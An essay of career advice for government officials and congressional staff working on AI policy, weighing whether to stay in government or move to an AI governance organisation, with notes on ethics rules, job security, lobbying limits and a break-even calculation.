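Ethics rules also matter once you become visible outside the office. Federal executive branch employees generally can't take outside pay for writing or speaking about their official duties. Unpaid articles may need a statement that the views are personal, and some agencies want to approve them first. The Hatch Act bars these employees from partisan political activity on duty or in government buildings, and from ever using their official position to influence an election. Career senior executives and staff at some security agencies face tighter limits.

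The Hatch Act doesn't cover congressional staff, who can campaign in their own time but not with official resources. House and Senate rules restrict fees for articles and speeches. The Civil Service Code requires British officials to serve governments of any party equally well. An article attacking a minister's AI policy would probably break the code, and departments expect staff to get permission before publishing anything about their work.

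Privately paid travel needs approval too. An executive branch agency can let an outside organisation pay for an official to attend a work-related meeting, but it has to agree beforehand. For House staff, the Ethics Committee decides. For example, a filing from the spring of 2026 shows that on February 6 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited a policy assistant on the House Science Committee to a three-day seminar on AI, with travel and hotel paid for and funding from an Alfred P. Sloan Foundation grant. Professors gave most of the talks, so such a trip is a useful supplement to company briefings, though MIT has its own interest in federal research money.

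The deadline for the ethics paperwork was March 2, more than four weeks before the trip. Guest and DeSaulnier (2026), the committee's chairman and senior Democrat, approved the trip and told the assistant to file disclosure forms from both traveller and sponsor, with the employing member's signature, within 15 days of returning. Staff who file annual financial disclosures must also report travel expenses above $525 from a single source. The approval letter is dated March 30, the day before the flight, so a staffer invited on a similar trip should keep their plans easy to cancel until the letter arrives.

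## Staying or moving to an AI governance organisation

An official who has built influence at work may still wonder whether the same effort would do more at a dedicated AI governance organisation. A federal employee asked 80,000 Hours a version of this question in February 2025, early in President Trump's second term.

### The February 2025 reply

In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, a federal employee who had worked on AI governance for almost four years was considering the private sector, nonprofits and a sideways move to the Department of Agriculture, since they cared about food. They held no leadership post and had doubted their own effectiveness even before the new administration arrived. The adviser answered that staying in federal service "could be worth it", if it was possible, because American policy might be the most important way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in the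 near future. Few federal staff understood AI deeply, the adviser added, and the political climate could make that shortage worse. The adviser was less keen on the Department of Agriculture, doubting that it would be any more stable or useful.

The adviser also allowed for burnout, saying that people who stayed should look for support from others in the same position and that nobody should make themselves miserable in a job they could not sustain. The adviser named RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Secure AI Project as alternatives, but warned that other departing federal employees might be applying too. Only the Secure AI Project is dedicated to AI governance, since RAND and Brookings are large general research organisations.

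This is sensible advice for the person who asked, who already worked on AI, but it applies less well to an official who spends a day or two a week on the subject. The adviser cited no data comparing people who stayed with people who left, and 80,000 Hours' later career review has none either. Such a comparison would be hard to do well, since people who leave probably differ from those who stay in ambition, seniority and luck.

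### Federal job security since then

The adviser expected "some gradual stabilisation" in government, but this has only partly happened. Hundreds of thousands of employees have retired, resigned or lost their jobs in federal service since January 2025, according to Yona's *Executive Order Strips Protections From More Career Federal Workers*. Science agencies alone lost nearly 118,000 people between September 2024 and February 2026, according to Government Executive. These totals cover all staff, so they don't show how AI specialists fared. New recruits were probably more likely to lose their jobs than long-serving staff who had added AI to an existing job, because one early round of firings targeted employees still on probation.

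Courts have since ruled against some of the cuts. AFGE, the largest union of federal employees, reports that a judge found the probationary firings unlawful in September 2025 and ordered agencies to correct the personnel files. The government appealed, and the appeal court did not hear the case until August 2026. Most of the layoffs that the union challenged in May 2025 never took place, and in September 2026 the government agreed to drop plans for layoffs during shutdowns. AFGE is a party to these cases and stresses its wins. Even so, a ruling that comes months after a dismissal is little help to someone who needed the salary in the meantime.

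Senior staff face a newer risk. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to move about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for posts that influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management's page *Schedule Policy/Career* describes these as career jobs that agencies still fill on merit. But Defense One (2026) reports that the people in them lose their protections against removal and their right to appeal. Their whistleblower complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel.

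Schedule Policy/Career covers eight thousand people, fewer than three in every thousand executive branch employees, but most of them are senior. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that 97% of the positions are at GS-15 or above. Commerce, which runs the export controls, is among the five departments with the most positions. The Office of Management and Budget, which writes the rules for agencies' own use of AI, listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, and some of its GS-13 and GS-14 staff lost protection too. This complicates the advice to stay, because 80,000 Hours recommends the civil service mainly to people who are already fairly senior.

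The category will probably grow. The administration first estimated that it would cover 50,000 employees, and Bednar suspects the administration started with a small group to improve its chances in court. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). That same month, agencies were advertising jobs as part of the category or as planned for it (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026) points to an appendix that lists every position in the category by agency, so officials can look up their own. They should also ask about the category before accepting a promotion.

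Several groups have sued. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress let presidents exempt only political appointees from these protections, not career staff. Bednar thinks the lower courts might agree but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reports better news for career staff outside the category: in October, a federal court rejected the administration's claim that the president's constitutional powers allow him to fire civil servants regardless of civil service law.

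### Congress changes hands in January

Whether congressional staff should stay or move may depend on their party. Democrats take control of both chambers, and gain subpoena power, on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The majority chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote, so 80,000 Hours generally rates majority jobs above minority ones.

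Now would be an odd time for a Democratic aide who knows AI to leave. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set rules for AI quickly, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for many bills on AI systems and data centres. The new majority will be hiring, and it will need people to draft those bills.

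Republican committee aides face the opposite problem. The majority usually gets about two-thirds of a House committee's staff, so many of these aides will have to move anyway. 80,000 Hours notes that people often spend time at contractors such as RAND while their party is out of power. But a Republican who understands AI will still be useful in Congress. The total in the Associated Press's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) is 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so most AI laws will need a Republican president's signature.

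The change will affect agency staff too. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. An export control specialist could spend much of 2027 preparing answers for Congress, which might give them more influence or might only take time away from other work.

### How the work differs

The main advantage of a dedicated organisation is that its staff can spend nearly the whole week on AI, apart from fundraising and administration, whereas an inside specialist may have to work to keep one day free for it. The organisation's staff can also change topic quickly when a more important question comes up.

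Staff at AI governance organisations also have more freedom to publish. Brundage (2024), who was then working on policy at OpenAI and had earlier worked at the Department of Energy, writes that government staff usually have less choice over their projects, because their job is to help the institution decide. Publishing is also harder for them, since readers may take a paper for the official position. Civil servants generally can't say publicly that a policy is wrong on the day the government announces it, as an outside researcher can, but they may be able to tell the person drafting it a month earlier.

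That month matters because policy papers often arrive too late to affect a decision or too early to be specific enough. Brundage argues that people with inside access can more easily see a decision coming, and that governments know far more than outsiders about which policies are feasible. Outsiders have a mixed record. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, who said most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if the test were getting policy implemented.

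80,000 Hours warns that most people in government don't prioritise AI safety, so it may be hard to keep your work focused on it there. At a dedicated organisation, colleagues can check a technical claim or point out that a proposal failed last year. But people who share an aim may also share blind spots. An official who has to persuade a sceptical budget office every week gets criticism that is hard to find among allies.

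Government work also carries a higher risk of doing harm. 80,000 Hours points out that a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report is to correct, and one of its worries is that officials will suppress technology that would have been very beneficial. But good policies are also hard to reverse once they are in place, and leaving doesn't remove the risk if someone less careful takes over your work.

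### Pay, hiring and the way back

In 2026, GS-13 pay in Washington starts at roughly $120,000 a year, and the ordinary federal scale tops out just below $200,000. Brundage lists salary among the biggest drawbacks of academia and civil society, but he compares them with government and industry together, and AI companies' pay probably accounts for much of the gap. Junior congressional aides are notoriously badly paid and may well earn more outside government. Pay and benefits at dedicated organisations vary so much that officials should compare an actual offer with what they have now. The federal pension, for example, requires five years' service, and the employee who wrote to 80,000 Hours was about a year short.

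Getting an offer may take a while. Recruiters for AI safety organisations describe receiving hundreds of applications per post, and 670 for one. One experienced applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some posts still stay empty for months because employers would rather wait than hire the wrong person. Government experience doesn't always impress employers, and one public health official reports hearing from several people that former government staff are too rigid for the field. These are a few people's accounts, and they cover AI safety in general, so former officials may have an easier time getting policy posts.

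Some people can return to government more easily than others. Federal employees with three years' continuous service generally stay eligible for life to be reinstated without a public competition. But agencies don't have to rehire them, and eligibility wouldn't help during a hiring freeze. A security clearance usually becomes harder to restore after two years away. Former congressional staff depend more on contacts and party affiliation, so working at an advocacy group that the other party dislikes could rule them out for some posts.

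### If the next few years are decisive

Some people in AI policy think the next one to four years will matter far more than the decades after them. They argue that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, and that progress could then become too fast for laws and institutions to keep up. Most of the useful decisions would have to be made before that happens. One advocate of this view puts the chance of AI reaching that point within a year at about 10%, so the argument doesn't depend on being sure of an early date.

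If they are right, part-time work looks badly inadequate. An official who spends 30% of their time on AI would do about 14 months of work over four years, and under four months if only one year remained. Waiting for promotion would make even less sense. The ideas that politicians will consider are also changing within months, and somebody has to work out the new ones in detail before anyone asks for them. Full-time researchers can do that, while an official with a full portfolio will mostly be reacting. An official may also have to spend the critical months carrying out a policy they believe is dangerous, without being able to say so in public. On this view, a secure job with good long-term prospects is worth little because the long term is in doubt.

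80,000 Hours accepts part of this. It suggests that people who expect the key decisions within three to five years focus on AI earlier in their careers. It still thinks building some career capital is worthwhile, unless they are confident that AI that can match people at most tasks will arrive by about 2027.

Short timelines can also be an argument for staying, because they favour people who are already close to decisions. If most of the good anyone can do comes during a few unpredictable policy windows, being there when one opens may matter more than the hours worked beforehand. Some of the people who mattered most in March 2020, at the start of the COVID pandemic, had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. An official who leaves gives up that position and may spend much of the remaining time applying for jobs.

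I find the reply persuasive only for officials who can name the decision they are close to.

A licensing officer who may have to rule on exports of AI models could influence decisions that matter in an AI crisis. An adviser on crop insurance also works close to decisions, but probably not any that would matter in that situation. Short AI timelines are a reason for that adviser to move to a dedicated AI governance organisation or a more relevant government office.

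### An invented example

Suppose an official spends 30% of their time on AI and has a 20% chance of losing that work after one year, through a layoff or a change of priorities. They could instead take a secure outside job entirely on AI. Over two years, they would expect to do 0.3 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.54 work-years on AI if they stayed, and 2 if they left. Staying is better only if an hour of AI work in the current job is worth more than about 3.7 hours in the outside one (2 ÷ 0.54). If the official could spend 60% of their time on AI, the figure would fall to about 1.9.

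The same sum for other cases gives these break-even values:

| Share of time on AI | No risk of losing the work | 20% risk after a year | 50% risk after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The share of time spent on AI affects the figure more than the risk of layoffs does. Doubling that share from 30% to 60% halves the figure, while removing the risk altogether lowers it only from 3.7 to 3.3. An official who worries mainly about layoffs may therefore gain more by negotiating another day a week for AI work.

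Nobody can measure how much more an hour in your current job is worth than an hour at an AI governance organisation. It could be worth ten times as much if you are drafting a licence condition, and close to nothing if nobody reads your memos. The value also varies from week to week, so a few days may justify the job even if the average doesn't show it.

The calculation also ignores who else would fill each post, which could reverse the result. If the outside organisation would otherwise hire someone four-fifths as good, the official's move adds only a fifth of 2 work-years, or 0.4. If nobody else at the agency would take on the AI work, staying adds the full 0.54, and is still the better choice even if an hour inside is worth only three-quarters of an hour outside. But if a capable colleague would take over inside and the outside post would stay empty, leaving looks better than the table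 suggests. The official can ask their manager, who will usually know whether anyone else could do the AI work, and the outside recruiter, who may reveal how close the second-choice candidate was.

Outside jobs also carry some risk, since many depend on a few donors. If the outside job has the same 20% risk, the break-even figure falls from 3.7 to 3.3. The calculation also leaves out harm, burnout and what the official would learn in each job.

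### Trying it before resigning

Applying while still employed tests the option with the least loss of pay and working time. Someone who resigns first and searches for six months loses six months' pay and cuts the outside total in the example from 2 work-years to 1.5. Once federal employees start seeking a job with an organisation, they generally can't work on matters that would affect its finances, so they should talk to their ethics office before their first serious conversation with the organisation.

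The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal staff to spend up to two years, with a possible extension, at a university, a state government or an eligible nonprofit while keeping their federal job. This can give them some sense of life outside government, which a detail to an AI office can't. They must normally return to federal service for as long as they were away, and not every AI organisation will qualify.

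Unpaid leave is another option, but the agency decides whether to grant it, and the employee remains bound by federal ethics rules. These can rule out some outside work, particularly representing an organisation to the government. Fellowships such as Horizon's and TechCongress, which places technology experts in Congress, can move an official closer to AI decisions without a permanent change of career. The official may not be able to return to their post afterwards, so it is worth checking beforehand.

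### Limits on lobbying after leaving

Former officials can usually research, write and advise colleagues straight away, because the restrictions on them mostly concern contacting the government on someone else's behalf. Former executive branch employees may never do this on a specific matter, such as a contract, licence or lawsuit, that they were substantially involved in. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year of service. Senior officials also have to wait at least a year before trying to influence their old agency on almost anything.

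In Congress, the one-year limit on lobbying covers only higher-paid staff. Former senior House aides can't lobby the office or committee they worked for, and former senior Senate aides can't lobby anyone in the Senate. For up to two years after they leave, British civil servants may need approval to take an outside job, and the government can attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying.

These rules matter little to a think tank hiring a researcher, but an advocacy group that wants a new hire to call their old committee would have to wait a year. That is a long time for someone who left because they expect advanced AI soon. The official should get written advice from the ethics office and show it to the new employer before accepting the job.

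### When it is time to go

One bad month is a poor reason to resign, but some problems are likely to last. If a manager has refused both more time for AI and a detail, the share of time in the example is unlikely to rise. If the decisions have moved to another department, the specialist should try to move there before looking outside. An official who can't name a decision that their AI work affected in the past year or could affect in the next has little reason to believe that an hour in their current job is worth several at an outside organisation.

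Pressure to mislead is more urgent. An official whose superiors want them to assess a system as safe despite evidence that it isn't should get legal advice at once, especially if they are in Schedule Policy/Career and have lost the independent route for complaints. Damage to health is reason enough to leave, as the February 2025 reply acknowledged. An official may also have good reason to move when nothing is wrong with their present job, if a dedicated organisation offers work on a specific problem that they are unusually well suited to and that nobody else is about to do.
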